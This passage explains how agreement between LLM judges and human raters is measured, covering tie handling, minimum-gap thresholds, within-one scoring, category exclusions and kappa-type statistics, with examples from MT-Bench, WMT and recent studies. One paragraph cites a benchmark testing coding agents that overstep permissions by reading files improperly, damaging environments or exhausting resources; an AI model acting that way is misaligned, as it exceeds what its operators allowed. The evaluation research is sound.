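| Handling of abstentions | Items | Accuracy | Cohen's kappa |
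|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude | 70 | 0.714 | 0.416 |
| Recode as "not met" | 100 | 0.700 | 0.394 |
| Keep as a third class | 100 | 0.600 | 0.370 |

Excluding abstentions measures how well the judge does when both it and the human give a verdict. Recoding abstentions as "not met" suits settings where the two have the same consequence, such as when an answer fails unless the judge passes it, but it erases the difference between a judge that abstains and one that gives a firm no. Keeping abstention as a third class tests whether the judge abstains on the same items as the human.

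The range is smaller here than in the running table of 100 comparisons because the two sides abstained on the same items more often. They agreed on 10 of the 30 excluded items, compared with 4 of the 32 comparisons dropped from the table. The coverage identity also holds here: 0.70 × 0.714 + 0.30 × 0.333 = 0.600.

Pairwise verdicts can also be recoded into two categories. Suppose A is a new model and the only question is whether it beats the old one, B. A tie then counts as "A did not win". In the running table, human and judge agree on this question in 78 of 100 comparisons. If the question is instead whether B wins, they also agree in 78%. Half credit is more than an arbitrary compromise, because half-credit agreement always equals the average of these two figures. A one-sided tie counts as a match in one recoding and a mismatch in the other.

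### The case for leaving ties out

The 85% that made MT-Bench well known can reasonably be defended. Zheng and colleagues published the results with and without ties and the number of votes behind each, which is more than many later papers do. Their main claim was also a comparison, that GPT-4 agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other, and it holds with or without ties. On the first part of the questions, with ties included, GPT-4 agreed with the experts 66% of the time and the experts agreed with each other 63% of the time; without ties, the figures were 85% and 81%. On the second part, they were 66% and 67% with ties, and 85% and 82% without.

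But this defence works only for GPT-4 in pairwise mode. On the first part of the questions, Claude-v1 was 9 points below the level of agreement between experts with ties included and 4 points above it without them. On the second part, pointwise GPT-4 was 8 points below the experts with ties, at 59% against 67%, and 2 points above them without ties. For both judges, the paper's evidence supports the claim that they match human agreement only if ties are excluded.

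The other argument is that many uses of a judge require a choice. If a system has to show its user one of two answers, it can't return a tie, so agreement about ties seems irrelevant. I think this is mostly right for *human* ties, because when a person finds two answers equally good, the judge can hardly choose wrongly.

The judge's own ties are another matter, because somebody still has to pick an answer. In the running table, the human chose a winner in 80 comparisons. The judge picked the same winner in 60 of these, the opposite winner in 8, and called a tie in 12. If the system tosses a coin for those 12, it will get about 6 right:

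(60 + 6) / 80 = 82.5%

This is the relevant figure for a forced choice, and it is lower than the 88% from dropping every tie. The gap can be much wider in real data. For the four judges of search passages, picking one of the two orders at random gives 72–74% agreement on the 2019 data, while leaving out the flips gives 85–93%.

Breaking ties by coin toss may understate a judge's accuracy if there is a better way to break them. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* examined 3,662 pairs with equal pointwise scores where the reference verdicts favoured one answer. When the judge compared the two answers directly, it picked a winner in 97.9% of these pairs and achieved 78.5% accuracy. A study that reports performance on forced choices should therefore force the choices and score all of them. If neither the human nor the judge can call a tie, and each pair gets a single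 verdict, two-way agreement covers every pair.

Leaving out the judge's ties makes sense when the judge can pass them on, for instance to a human reviewer. Accuracy on the remaining comparisons then describes the judge's actual work, and coverage shows how much is left for the reviewer. But even then, researchers can't remove in advance the comparisons that humans would call ties, because new data has no human verdicts.

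In the running table, the judge would pick a winner in 84 comparisons and no winner in the other 16. Of those 84 picks, 60 would match the human's, 8 would be the opposite, and 16 would be in comparisons the human called a tie. If either answer is acceptable when the human called a tie, the judge makes an acceptable choice 90% of the time (76/84). If picking a winner there is a mistake, for example because the verdicts feed into a ranking of models, the judge is right 71% of the time (60/84). The 88% applies to neither case, because calculating it requires knowing which comparisons a person would have tied.

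## Requiring a minimum gap between answers

Researchers who drop ties can also require a minimum gap, keeping a comparison only if the two answers' scores differ by at least a set amount, such as two points out of ten. This usually raises reported agreement, because judges tend to make more mistakes on close pairs.

Several other rules also use a threshold or a cut-off, though they don't all remove comparisons:

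| Rule | What researchers start with | What they remove | Why agreement rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum gap in human scores | A human score for each answer | Pairs with similar human scores | The remaining pairs are easier, and their human labels are more reliable |
| Minimum gap or confidence for the judge | The judge's scores or probabilities | Pairs on which the judge was nearly undecided | The judge's shakiest verdicts no longer count |
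| Unanimous or strong human preferences | Several votes per pair, or a rating of how strong each preference is | Split votes and slight preferences | Clear pairs are easier, and their labels are more reliable |
| Agreement within one point | Two scores for the same answer | Nothing | Near misses count as matches |
| Excluding weak categories | Results for each type of item | The types on which judge and human agree least | The average loses its lowest parts |

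### How the same judge goes from 75% to 92%

A simple model shows how large the effect of a minimum gap can be. Suppose every pair of answers, A and B, has a true quality gap g, which is positive when A is better. The gaps follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The human always picks the better answer. The judge's estimate of the gap is g plus an error drawn independently from the same distribution, and the judge picks A if the estimate is positive.

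If A is better by g, the judge picks A whenever its error is above −g. This happens with probability Φ(g), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. Now keep only the pairs with a gap of at least t in either direction. The two directions are mirror images, so it is enough to average Φ(g) over the gaps above t. With φ for the height of the bell curve, and because Φ(g)φ(g) integrates to ½Φ(g)²:

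agreement = ∫ₜ^∞ Φ(g)φ(g) dg / (1 − Φ(t)) = ½(1 − Φ(t)²) / (1 − Φ(t)) = (1 + Φ(t)) / 2

Coverage is the share of gaps above t or below −t, which is 2(1 − Φ(t)). Putting the two together gives:

agreement = 1 − coverage / 4

| Minimum gap t | Coverage | Agreement on kept pairs | Agreement on dropped pairs | Judge error needed for the same score on all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 75% | none dropped | 1.00 |
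| 0.5 | 62% | 85% | 60% | 0.53 |
| 1 | 32% | 92% | 67% | 0.25 |

The last column gives the standard deviation of the judge's error. Without a threshold, the judge would need errors about half as large to score 85%, and a quarter as large to score 92%. A reader who sees only "92% agreement" can't tell whether the researchers found a much better judge or left out two thirds of the pairs.

Setting the threshold on the judge's scores instead gives the same curve, because in this model the human's and the judge's scores are interchangeable once they are on the same scale. Keeping the 32% of pairs with the widest gaps in the *judge's* scores therefore also gives 92%. However, only the judge's threshold can also be used on new data.

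*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) offers such a threshold as a setting. If two answers' scores differ by no more than a chosen tolerance, the method declares a tie. It can also declare a tie when the judge's two most likely verdicts have similar probabilities. The researchers measured the tolerance's effect on how often the judge contradicts itself. Its effect on agreement with humans would depend on the rule for counting the extra ties.

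A threshold on the judge's side can also arise without anyone choosing one. In *Ties Matter*, Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023) sorted an automatic metric's finely graded translation scores into a few buckets of equal width, so that close scores became ties. They then computed the correlation between metric and human scores for each source sentence and averaged the results. If all the translations of a sentence fell into one bucket, its correlation was undefined, and such sentences are usually left out of the average. With few buckets, the average correlation rose by a large margin, even though the metric's scores contained less information. The excluded sentences were mostly those whose translations were hard to tell apart.

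### Close and clear contests on MT-Bench

Zheng and colleagues measured agreement between GPT-4 and humans separately for each pair of models on MT-Bench, excluding tied votes. Agreement rose with the gap between the models' win rates, from about 70% for models with similar win rates to nearly 100% for the pairs with the largest gap.

The 85% quoted for MT-Bench is therefore an average over easy and hard contests, and it depends on which models took part. One of the six was LLaMA-13B, a base model not trained to follow instructions, which won between 2% and 15% of its contests, depending on the type of question. GPT-4 won between 49% and 77%. People usually want a judge to separate closely matched models, and if they used the same judge on only those, they should expect agreement nearer to 70%, where a coin toss would give 50%.

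The breakdown is based on the gap between *models*, which is only a rough guide to the gap between two particular answers because a weaker model sometimes gives the better one. Sorting by the gap between answers could well produce an even steeper rise.

Researchers can also build a minimum gap into a test set when they choose the pairs, as Yu and colleagues did with their search passages. Although they remove no close pairs afterwards, accuracy on such a set is weak evidence of how a judge performs on close pairs, unless they deliberately included some.

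Filtering by strength of preference has a similar effect. Suppose the human in the running table had also marked each choice as clear or slight. Human and judge both picked a winner in 68 of the 100 comparisons and picked the same one in 60. The split below is invented, but it adds up to those totals:

| Human preference | Comparisons | Same winner | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 40 | 38 | 95% |
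| Slight | 28 | 22 | 79% |
| Both | 68 | 60 | 88% |

A study that kept only clear preferences would report 95% for verdicts that began at 64%, with a coverage of 40%.

### The 25-point rule in machine translation

Researchers in machine translation adopted a minimum gap several years before LLM judges became common. Every year, the Workshop on Machine Translation (WMT) compares automatic metrics, which score translations much as a pointwise judge scores answers. To test the metrics, the organisers needed human scores for individual sentences, and *Tangled up in BLEU* (2020) describes how they collected them in 2019. Raters marked each translation on a slider from 0 to 100. The organisers used control items to filter out careless work, and standardised each rater's scores because some people mark more harshly than others.

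Even so, one person's score for one sentence is noisy. *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation* (2019) explains how to find the number of ratings that makes a score stable. Researchers collect many ratings for a sample of sentences and check how well the average of the first few correlates with the average of the rest. They increase the number of ratings in the first average until the correlation is high enough, then collect that many ratings for every sentence.

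According to *Reproducibility Issues for BERT-based Evaluation Metrics* (2022), the WMT organisers wanted at least 15 ratings per translation but often had fewer. When they did, they used the scores to judge which of two translations was better, and tested the metrics on those judgements. They did this in 2017 for translations from English into every language except Russian and Chinese, and in 2018 and 2019 for all languages.

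A pair of translations counted only if their scores were at least 25 points apart. *Unbabel's Participation in the WMT20 Metrics Shared Task* (2020) links this minimum to the rating scale, which had marks at 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100, so the scores had to differ by at least one full step. The organisers discarded closer pairs because it was unclear which translation was better.

The rule may have had a side effect on metrics trained on the same data. The translation company Unbabel trained one metric on the filtered pairs. It did well on individual sentences but worse than the company's other metrics at scoring whole translation systems, which surprised the team. They believe it had learned to separate clear cases and did poorly on the rest. This explanation is plausible, though they didn't test it. A sentence-level test made of similarly filtered pairs would probably not have revealed the weakness.

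The case for requiring a minimum gap weakened when the human scores improved. From 2020, WMT used scores from expert translators, who mark the errors in each translation, instead of crowdsourced slider scores. Deutsch and colleagues argue that a tie or small difference between expert scores is more likely to reflect a real tie or small difference in quality. In the 2022 data, 42% to 53% of pairs were tied, depending on the languages, and in most of the tied pairs neither translation contained an error. Removing all the ties would discard about half the test and make it impossible to see which metrics can detect equally good translations. WMT had already switched in 2021 from a statistic that ignored human ties to one that takes them into account.

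A minimum gap can be sensible for noisy scores and harmful for reliable ones, so anyone applying this rule to an LLM judge first needs to know how noisy the human scores are.

### Separating bad labels from hard pairs

The reason to use a threshold on human scores is that it removes pairs the human may have labelled wrongly, which makes the test fairer. But it also makes the test easier by removing pairs that are hard to judge.

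The normal model can show both effects if the human also makes errors. Suppose the human's errors are independent of the judge's but equally large. Researchers then keep the 32% of pairs with the widest gaps in the *human's* scores:

| | All pairs | Kept pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Human picks the better answer | 75% | 92% |
| Judge picks the better answer | 75% | 82% |
| Human and judge agree | 67% | 80% |

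The threshold does improve the labels a lot, from 75% correct to 92%. Without it, the judge agrees with the human on only 67% of pairs, even though it is right on 75%. But the 80% agreement reported with the threshold is higher than the judge's accuracy on all pairs, because about half of the increase comes from keeping easier pairs. Some smaller threshold would produce exactly 75%, but nobody could identify it without already knowing which answers were better.

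Collecting repeat ratings improves the labels without making the test easier, because coverage stays at 100%. In the same model, averaging four human ratings per pair raises agreement on all pairs from 67% to 72%, and averaging fifteen raises it to 74%, close to the judge's true accuracy. But repeat ratings cost more, which is why WMT used a threshold instead.

Requiring unanimous votes takes fewer resources but can remove many comparisons. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues, 2026) asked 288 people which of two arguments for banning single-use plastics was better. Each person judged 10 pairs from a pool of 50, or nearly 60 votes per pair. Participants had to pick a winner, and two people judging the same pair agreed only 56% of the time.

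That figure is enough to estimate the effect of a unanimity rule. If a share p of people prefers A, two random people agree with probability 1 − 2p(1 − p), and three all agree with probability 1 − 3p(1 − p). So if two people agree 56% of the time on average, three agree about 34% of the time. A study with three raters per pair that kept only unanimous verdicts would lose about two thirds of its comparisons. With nearly 60 votes per pair, researchers can keep every pair and compare the judge with a fairly stable majority.

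Unanimity among a few raters doesn't guarantee a good label either. If two thirds of people prefer A, three raters will be unanimous a third of the time, and one in nine of those unanimous votes will be for B.

**A plot of agreement against the gap** costs nothing extra when the human scores already exist. It shows the results for every threshold at once, so readers don't have to accept the one the researchers picked. It is most useful with a second line for agreement between two human raters:

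- If both lines fall towards 50% at small gaps, the human labels there contain little information, and leaving those pairs out is reasonable.
- If the human raters still agree with each other at small gaps but the judge doesn't agree with them, the judge is missing differences that people can see. A threshold would hide this.
- If the judge's line is flat, it does equally well on close and clear pairs. This may mean that its mistakes come from something other than closeness, such as a preference for long answers. It may also mean that the human scores are too noisy to show which pairs are close. A threshold would then shrink the sample without raising agreement.

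Fixing the threshold in advance prevents researchers from picking whichever value gives the best result. In the normal model, agreement always rises with the threshold. A minimum gap of 2 gives 99% agreement but keeps only 5% of the pairs, so researchers can't use agreement to decide where to stop. They can use the human ratings instead. For example, before running the judge, they could choose the smallest gap at which a second group of raters confirms the first group's preference 90% of the time. This is still a choice, but it doesn't depend on how well the judge performs.

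### Counting a near miss as agreement

When humans and the judge both score answers on a scale, researchers can compare the scores directly instead of using them to pick winners. Exact agreement counts only identical scores, while within-one agreement also counts scores that differ by one point. Neither measure removes any items, so coverage stays at 100% and doesn't show that the within-one standard is looser.

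Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026), in *M-GATE*, report both. In one part of their benchmark, a model translates an English sentence into another language and back, and three LLM judges rate from 1 to 5 how much of the meaning survived. Three professional linguists rated 300 of the same items. The last row below is calculated for comparison:

| Raters compared | Exact | Within one point |
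|---|---|---|
| LLM judges with each other | 59% | 92% |
| Linguists with each other | 51% | 79% |
| Two raters scoring at random | 20% | 52% |

The looser standard adds 33 points for the judges, 28 for the linguists and 32 for random scores. Neither of the first two rows compares a judge with a human. The researchers make that comparison mainly with the correlation between the judges' average and the linguists' average.

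Burkert and colleagues use within-one agreement as one of their two main measures because exact agreement on a five-point scale is naturally low. This is reasonable, since two careful people can easily differ over whether a loss of meaning is "minor". Exact agreement also makes no distinction between a judge that scores 4 when the human scores 5 and one that scores 1, although the first is much closer.

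Within-one agreement can be high for reasons unrelated to the judge's quality. If human and judge use only 4 and 5, agreement is always 100%. Most translations in normal use score near the top of this scale, so a random sample would have inflated the figure. The researchers avoided this by drawing equal numbers of items from four score bands, from lowest to highest. Even if the human scores are spread equally over the five points, a judge that gives every item a 3 reaches 60%.

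Within-one agreement can also hide a reversed verdict. Suppose a human gives answer A a 4 and answer B a 5, while the judge gives A a 5 and B a 4. Both of the judge's scores are within one point of the human's, so within-one agreement is 100%, even though the judge picked the wrong winner.

How much this matters depends on what the scores are for. If a score of 1 or 2 triggers a manual review, a judge that confuses 4 and 5 does no harm. If the scores rank models, a one-point error can matter a lot. The average scores of four strong models on the full set of *M-GATE* translations ranged from 4.33 to 4.51, so the one-point tolerance was more than five times the gap between the best and worst models. Averaging over many sentences reduces random errors, but a judge that consistently gave one model half a point too much would change the ranking, and within-one agreement might not reveal it.

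### Leaving out the categories where the judge does badly

Researchers can also raise agreement by removing a whole type of item. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, did this openly and published the results with and without the exclusions. They tested whether models with web search can write correct bibliographic entries. A program checked most of the fields in each entry, such as the title, the year and the DOI (a publication's permanent identifier). An LLM judge then classified the errors that the program couldn't resolve as partly correct, taken from a different paper or invented. A human annotator classified 521 of the same fields:

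| Fields included | Number | Agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 521 | 80.4% | 0.67 |
| Without entry type | 482 | 86.5% | 0.77 |
| Without entry type and DOI | 406 | 91.1% | 0.84 |

Rao and Callison-Burch note that 0.67 is below 0.70, a common benchmark for substantial agreement. Removing 39 items was enough to raise the figure above 0.70. The judge and human agreed on only 43% of the 115 items removed in total.

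The researchers justify the exclusions by explaining the disagreements. When a model labelled a journal article as a conference paper, the judge marked the entry type as invented, while the human marked it as partly correct because the two types are related. When a model gave the DOI of a preprint instead of the published version, the judge treated it as belonging to a different paper, while the human recognised the two as versions of the same work. These two differences account for 66 of the 102 disagreements.

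This is a better argument than saying that the judge did badly on those fields. The judge was following a different rule from the human, and a clearer prompt might fix that. Requiring a minimum gap of any size would not have revealed the problem, because these weren't close cases. The disagreements also had little effect on the paper's main result. Replacing the judge's labels with the human's in the sample changed the measured accuracy of the bibliographic fields by less than 0.2 percentage points.

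Still, the 0.84 covers only seven of the nine fields on which the benchmark uses the judge. It would be the right figure if the benchmark also dropped the other two fields from its results, or if a corrected judge reached it on all nine fields in a new sample. The sample would have to be new because the researchers identified the weak fields from the same 521 items. In any study with several categories, agreement will be lower in some than in others, partly by chance, and leaving out the lowest always raises the overall percentage.

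## Kappa and other chance-corrected statistics

In the bibliographic study by Rao and Callison-Burch, leaving out two fields raised Cohen's kappa from 0.67 to 0.84. Correcting for chance doesn't undo the effect of exclusions, because the calculation uses only the comparisons that remain.

### Kappa on the 100 comparisons

The formula for Cohen's kappa is:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

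Chance agreement is how often the two sides would match if each used its labels as often as it actually did, but without regard to the answers. In the running table, the human chose A in 40% of comparisons and the judge in 42%, so independent verdicts would both be A in 0.40 × 0.42 = 16.8% of them. Adding the figures for B and for ties gives:

chance agreement = 0.168 + 0.168 + (0.20 × 0.16) = 0.368

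κ = (0.64 − 0.368) / (1 − 0.368) = 0.43

Removing ties changes both the observed agreement and the chance agreement:

| Comparisons kept | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 64% | 37% | 0.43 |
| Judge ties dropped | 71% | 40% | 0.52 |
| Human ties dropped | 75% | 42.5% | 0.57 |
| Ties by either side dropped | 88% | 50% | 0.76 |

When only two verdicts are left, chance agreement rises, but observed agreement rises more, so kappa increases from 0.43 to 0.76 for the same judge and human.

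Kappa does detect useless judges, since a judge that always calls a tie and one that picks A or B by coin toss both have a kappa of 0.

### Weighted kappa

Ordinary kappa treats every mismatch as equally bad. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses, which requires putting the verdicts in order. For pairwise judging, the natural order is A, tie, B.

With linear weights, observed agreement is the half-credit figure of 78%. Chance would produce 51.6%:

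κ (linear) = (0.78 − 0.516) / (1 − 0.516) = 0.55

With quadratic weights, a one-sided tie counts as three quarters of an agreement. Observed agreement becomes 85%, chance agreement 59%, and kappa 0.63. So the full table of 100 comparisons has a kappa of 0.43, 0.55 or 0.63, depending on the weighting.

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) adds linearly weighted kappa wherever verdicts have an order. The weighting makes sense for scores from 1 to 5, and for ties where a judge has compared two answers and found them equal. It is harder to defend for flipped verdicts, because a flip isn't a middle position.

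The choice of weights can matter a great deal in real data. So (2026), in *The Profit Alignment Problem*, studied whether telling a model to maximise profit makes it more relaxed about ambiguous safety reports. A panel of three LLM judges labelled each response conservative, neutral or permissive, and two people labelled a sample of 100:

| Raters compared | Agreement | Kappa | Quadratic kappa | Kappa for permissive or not |
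|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two people | 76% | 0.557 | 0.806 | 0.677 |
| Judge panel and first person | 76% | 0.550 | 0.771 | 0.705 |
| Judge panel and second person | 90% | 0.822 | 0.929 | 0.805 |

The two people's kappa rises from 0.557 to 0.806 with quadratic weighting because most of their 24 disagreements were between neighbouring labels. The published coefficients imply that at most six were between conservative and permissive. The quadratic figure fairly describes raters who seldom choose opposite labels. But the paper's main result is the share of permissive responses, which treats neutral and conservative labels alike. The last column is therefore the relevant one, and So bases his case for the panel on it.

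### The study of 21 judges

The largest comparison of raw agreement with kappa comes from Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*. In March and April 2026, they ran 21 judge models from nine providers on three benchmarks, collecting about 541,000 judgments in 118 runs:

| Benchmark | Items | What the reference verdict is | Range of kappa | Average gap between exact match and kappa |
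|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 2,391 | Human preference: A, B or tie | 0.376–0.511 | 39 points |
| JudgeBench | 350 | Which answer is correct | 0.271–0.875 | 24 points |
| RewardBench | 2,981 | Which answer the benchmark marks as better | 0.616–0.898 | 10 points |

The researchers measured agreement with the reference, consistency across repeated runs, and bias. They set the temperature to 0, which makes a model's output as repeatable as possible, and turned off or limited the models' built-in reasoning.

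The study's main finding is that exact match (raw agreement without ties) exceeded kappa on MT-Bench by 34 to 41 points for every judge. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa, 0.511, with an exact match of 0.849.

The ranking of the judges also depended on the benchmark. Llama 3.3 70B was fifth by kappa on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench. The abstract gives the largest shift as 14 places, but the full results show 15. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4, three generations of OpenAI models, had almost the same kappa on MT-Bench (0.451, 0.451 and 0.457) but very different kappas on JudgeBench (0.309, 0.487 and 0.606).

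Norman and colleagues also used a chance-corrected statistic, Krippendorff's alpha, to compare each judge with itself across repeated runs. A judge can score highly on this measure while repeating the same mistakes. Qwen 3 8B had the highest alpha, 0.992, but also one of the strongest biases towards an answer's position and one of the lowest kappas on JudgeBench. Bias towards longer answers was tiny for all 21 judges, though the researchers tested it with only one prompt format.

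### What accounts for the gap

Norman and colleagues attribute the gap on MT-Bench to chance. They write that with three balanced labels, and so a chance agreement of about one third, an exact match of 0.80 to 0.85 corresponds to a kappa near 0.48. The formula gives a much higher figure. For 85% agreement:

- **Three balanced labels:** (0.85 − 0.333) / 0.667 = 0.775
- **Two balanced labels:** (0.85 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.70

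The two-label figure applies because the study drops ties from exact match the same way Zheng and colleagues do. For chance correction alone to lower 0.849 to 0.511, chance agreement would have to be 69%. Both sides would then have to favor the same position, each choosing it about 81% of the time, which contradicts the description of the labels as balanced.

Putting the ties back explains the numbers better. With chance at one third, the 66% that Zheng and colleagues reported for GPT-4 with ties included gives a kappa of 0.49. If the new study left ties out of exact match but kept them in kappa, its gap has two parts:

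| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Average of 21 judges |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match, ties dropped | 0.849 | 0.830 |
| Kappa expected on the same comparisons | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Reported kappa | 0.511 | 0.444 |
| Gap from correcting for chance | 15 points | 17 points |
| Gap left over, probably from ties | 19 points | 22 points |

The paper doesn't say whether kappa included ties. Its appendix says that exact match excludes them and describes kappa as the standard formula for two raters. The researchers planned to release their code on publication. Still, three patterns in the results suggest that kappa included ties.

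On RewardBench, kappa is close to twice the exact match minus one, which is what the formula gives for two balanced labels. GPT-5.4, for example, has an exact match of 0.940 and a kappa of 0.879. The benchmark has no human ties to add back.

JudgeBench has no reference ties either, but judges can still declare ties. Gemini 3.1 Pro has a higher exact match than Claude Opus 4.6 on this benchmark (0.964 against 0.956) but a lower kappa (0.841 against 0.875). This is very hard to explain if both statistics cover the same comparisons. It would make sense if Gemini declared ties on about 5% of the items and those ties counted as misses only in kappa.

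Third, alpha is nearly the same as kappa unless the two sides use labels at different rates. On RewardBench the two statistics are identical to three decimal places. On MT-Bench, alpha is lower for every judge, by 0.014 on average. Suppose people tied 25% of the comparisons, a judge tied 5%, and both tied 3%, and they picked the same winner in 83% of the comparisons that neither tied. Kappa would then be 0.42 and alpha 0.41, close to the actual averages of 0.44 and 0.43. These tie rates are invented, but they aren't unusual for an LLM judge.

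The smaller gaps on the other two benchmarks also count against the original explanation. Cohen's correction predicts that the gap grows as labels go from "balanced ternary to imbalanced binary", though Norman and colleagues write the opposite. At 85% agreement, the correction subtracts 7.5 points with three balanced labels, 15 with two balanced labels, and more with two unbalanced ones. As *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* points out, kappa is higher when raters use all categories about equally often.

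A kappa near 0.44 is still a reasonable summary of how well these judges reproduce three-way human verdicts. But the gap of 34 to 41 points doesn't measure how much of the exact match was due to chance, and using it to discount another study's tie-free percentage would discount too much.

### When one label is rare

Kappa also depends on how common each label is. In 1990, Feinstein and Cicchetti described cases in which two raters agreed on nearly everything and still had a low kappa. Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, give a pair of tables that show the problem. Here the two raters are a human and a judge who each pass or fail 100 replies:

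| | Both pass | Only the human passes | Only the judge passes | Both fail | Agreement | Chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even labels | 40 | 9 | 6 | 45 | 85% | 50% | 0.70 |
| Mostly passes | 80 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 85% | 78% | 0.32 |

When the judge and the humans both pass most replies, they will often match by luck, so there is less room to do better than chance. The same 15 disagreements then lower kappa by more than twice as much.

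Whether this is a flaw depends on what the judge is for. In the second row, the judge caught only 5 of the 10 replies that the human failed, and it also failed 10 that the human passed. That makes it a poor judge for finding bad replies, which the kappa of 0.32 reflects better than the 85% agreement does.

A stronger objection is that kappa can change even when the raters' accuracy doesn't. Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, derives kappa for two raters with fixed accuracy and independent errors. If both are right 95% of the time on passes and fails alike, they agree on 90.5% of items, however many fails there are. His formula gives a kappa of 0.81 when half the items are fails, 0.45 when 5% are, and 0.14 when 1% are. Two studies could therefore report very different kappas for equally accurate judges.

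*High Agreement and High Prevalence* recommends a different statistic once one label exceeds 60%, which seems too cautious. For the two raters above, moving from an even split to 60% lowers kappa only from 0.81 to 0.80. Kappa drops substantially only when one label is much more common than that.

RewardBench is an extreme case because its standard loader for judges that write out a verdict always puts the better answer in position A. The reference label is therefore always A, so chance agreement equals observed agreement and every judge has a kappa of 0. Norman and colleagues randomized the order of the answers and got kappas of 0.616 to 0.898.

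Feinstein and Cicchetti described a second oddity of kappa. When two raters use a label at very different rates, chance agreement falls and kappa can rise. In two of Shankar and Bangdiwala's tables, the raters agree on 60% of items. Kappa is 0.13 when one rater says "yes" 60% of the time and the other 70%, and 0.26 when the rates are 60% and 30%.

Safety evaluations often involve rare labels. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) tests whether coding agents overstep their permissions. Its judge, Gemini-3-Flash, had a kappa of 0.85 with human annotators on improper file reading, but −0.01 on damage to the computing environment and −0.02 on exhausting its resources. According to the paper, the last two values are negative because those violations are rare and "mechanically deflate κ despite high raw concordance".

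That explanation is incomplete. With two labels, kappa is negative only if the number of items both sides flagged times the number neither flagged is smaller than the number only the human flagged times the number only the judge flagged. When nearly everything is unflagged, this usually means that the human and the judge never flagged the same item. The sample may have been too small to show whether the judge can detect such violations, but high raw agreement doesn't show that it can.

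Kappa is sometimes uninformative. Zhao and colleagues left it out when they checked their human labels because they had built the pairs so that one answer should nearly always win. On one set, two annotators agreed on 49 of 50 pairs. If one chose the expected answer every time and the other did so 49 times, kappa would be 0.

Researchers disagree about whether kappa is suitable for skewed labels. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), which tests judges on replies to users with psychosis, chose kappa on the grounds that it is robust to imbalance. *Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis* (2026) rejected it because it "collapses under class imbalance". Both are partly right, since a judge can't get a high kappa by giving the most common label every time, but kappas from samples with different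 mixes of labels can't be compared.

Researchers can also be too quick to blame prevalence for a low kappa. Li and colleagues cite a medical study with 80% agreement and a kappa of 0.59 as an example of the effect of one dominant category. Those figures imply a chance agreement of about 51%. If there were only two labels, an even split would give almost exactly the same chance agreement.

### Other definitions of chance

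Most alternatives to kappa keep its formula and change the chance term. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) explains that chance agreement is derived from a model of how raters would assign labels if they weren't responding to the items, rather than observed directly. In the table below, h and j are the shares of items to which the human and the judge give a label, m is their average, K is the number of labels, and the sums run over all labels. The last column is for a useless judge that passes all 100 replies when the human passes 95.

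| Statistic | Chance agreement | Even labels, 85% agreement | Mostly passes, 85% agreement | Judge always passes, 95% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | sum of h × j | 0.70 | 0.32 | 0 |
| Scott's pi | sum of m² | 0.70 | 0.31 | −0.03 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | as pi, with a small-sample correction | 0.70 | 0.32 | −0.02 |
| PABAK | 1/K | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Gwet's AC1 | sum of m(1 − m), divided by K − 1 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
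| Balanced accuracy | none | 85% | 69% | 50% |

All the statistics tell the same story when labels are even. They part ways when one label dominates, which is when the choice matters.

**Scott's pi** assumes that both raters share one set of label frequencies. This assumption suits two interchangeable annotators better than a human and a judge with different labeling habits. Pi is never higher than kappa, and it equals kappa when both raters use labels at the same rates. It has the same trouble with rare labels as kappa.

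Chance correction can still reveal a weak judge. In *Judging the Judges* (2024), Llama-3 8B agreed with human annotators well over 80% of the time but had a pi of only 0.59. Gemma 2B had higher raw agreement than a simple exact-match check of the answers, but the lowest pi of all the judges.

**Krippendorff's alpha** extends the same idea to any number of raters, to missing ratings and to ordered or numerical scores. With two raters, unordered labels and N fully rated items, it equals pi + (1 − pi)/(2N). On 100 items, the two differ by less than 0.01 for any pi above 0, so reporting alpha alongside pi adds almost no information.

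Prevalence-adjusted and bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK) assumes that raters who guess would use every label equally often. With two labels, it equals 2p − 1, where p is the raw agreement rate as a proportion. It changes with prevalence only if raw agreement does, but it adds no information to the raw agreement rate.

**Gwet's AC1** assumes that raters match by chance only when at least one of them is guessing. With two labels, a guess matches half the time. AC1 estimates how often raters guess as 4m(1 − m), where m is the share of all ratings that use one of the labels. This estimate is 1 when the raters use both labels equally and close to 0 when one label dominates. Multiplying it by one half gives AC1's chance agreement, 2m(1 − m), which equals the chance *disagreement* under Scott's pi.

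The flaw is in the estimate of guessing, which assumes that raters who produce lopsided labels rarely guess. A judge that passes everything without reading also produces lopsided labels, which is why the useless judge in the last column gets 0.95.

Gwet's example has a similar weakness. Two raters classify 125 people and agree on 118, or 94%. One rater marks two people as negative and the other marks five, with none in common, so the data offer no evidence that they can recognise the same negative case. Pi is −0.03, which Gwet considers the opposite of what intuition suggests, while AC1 is 0.94.

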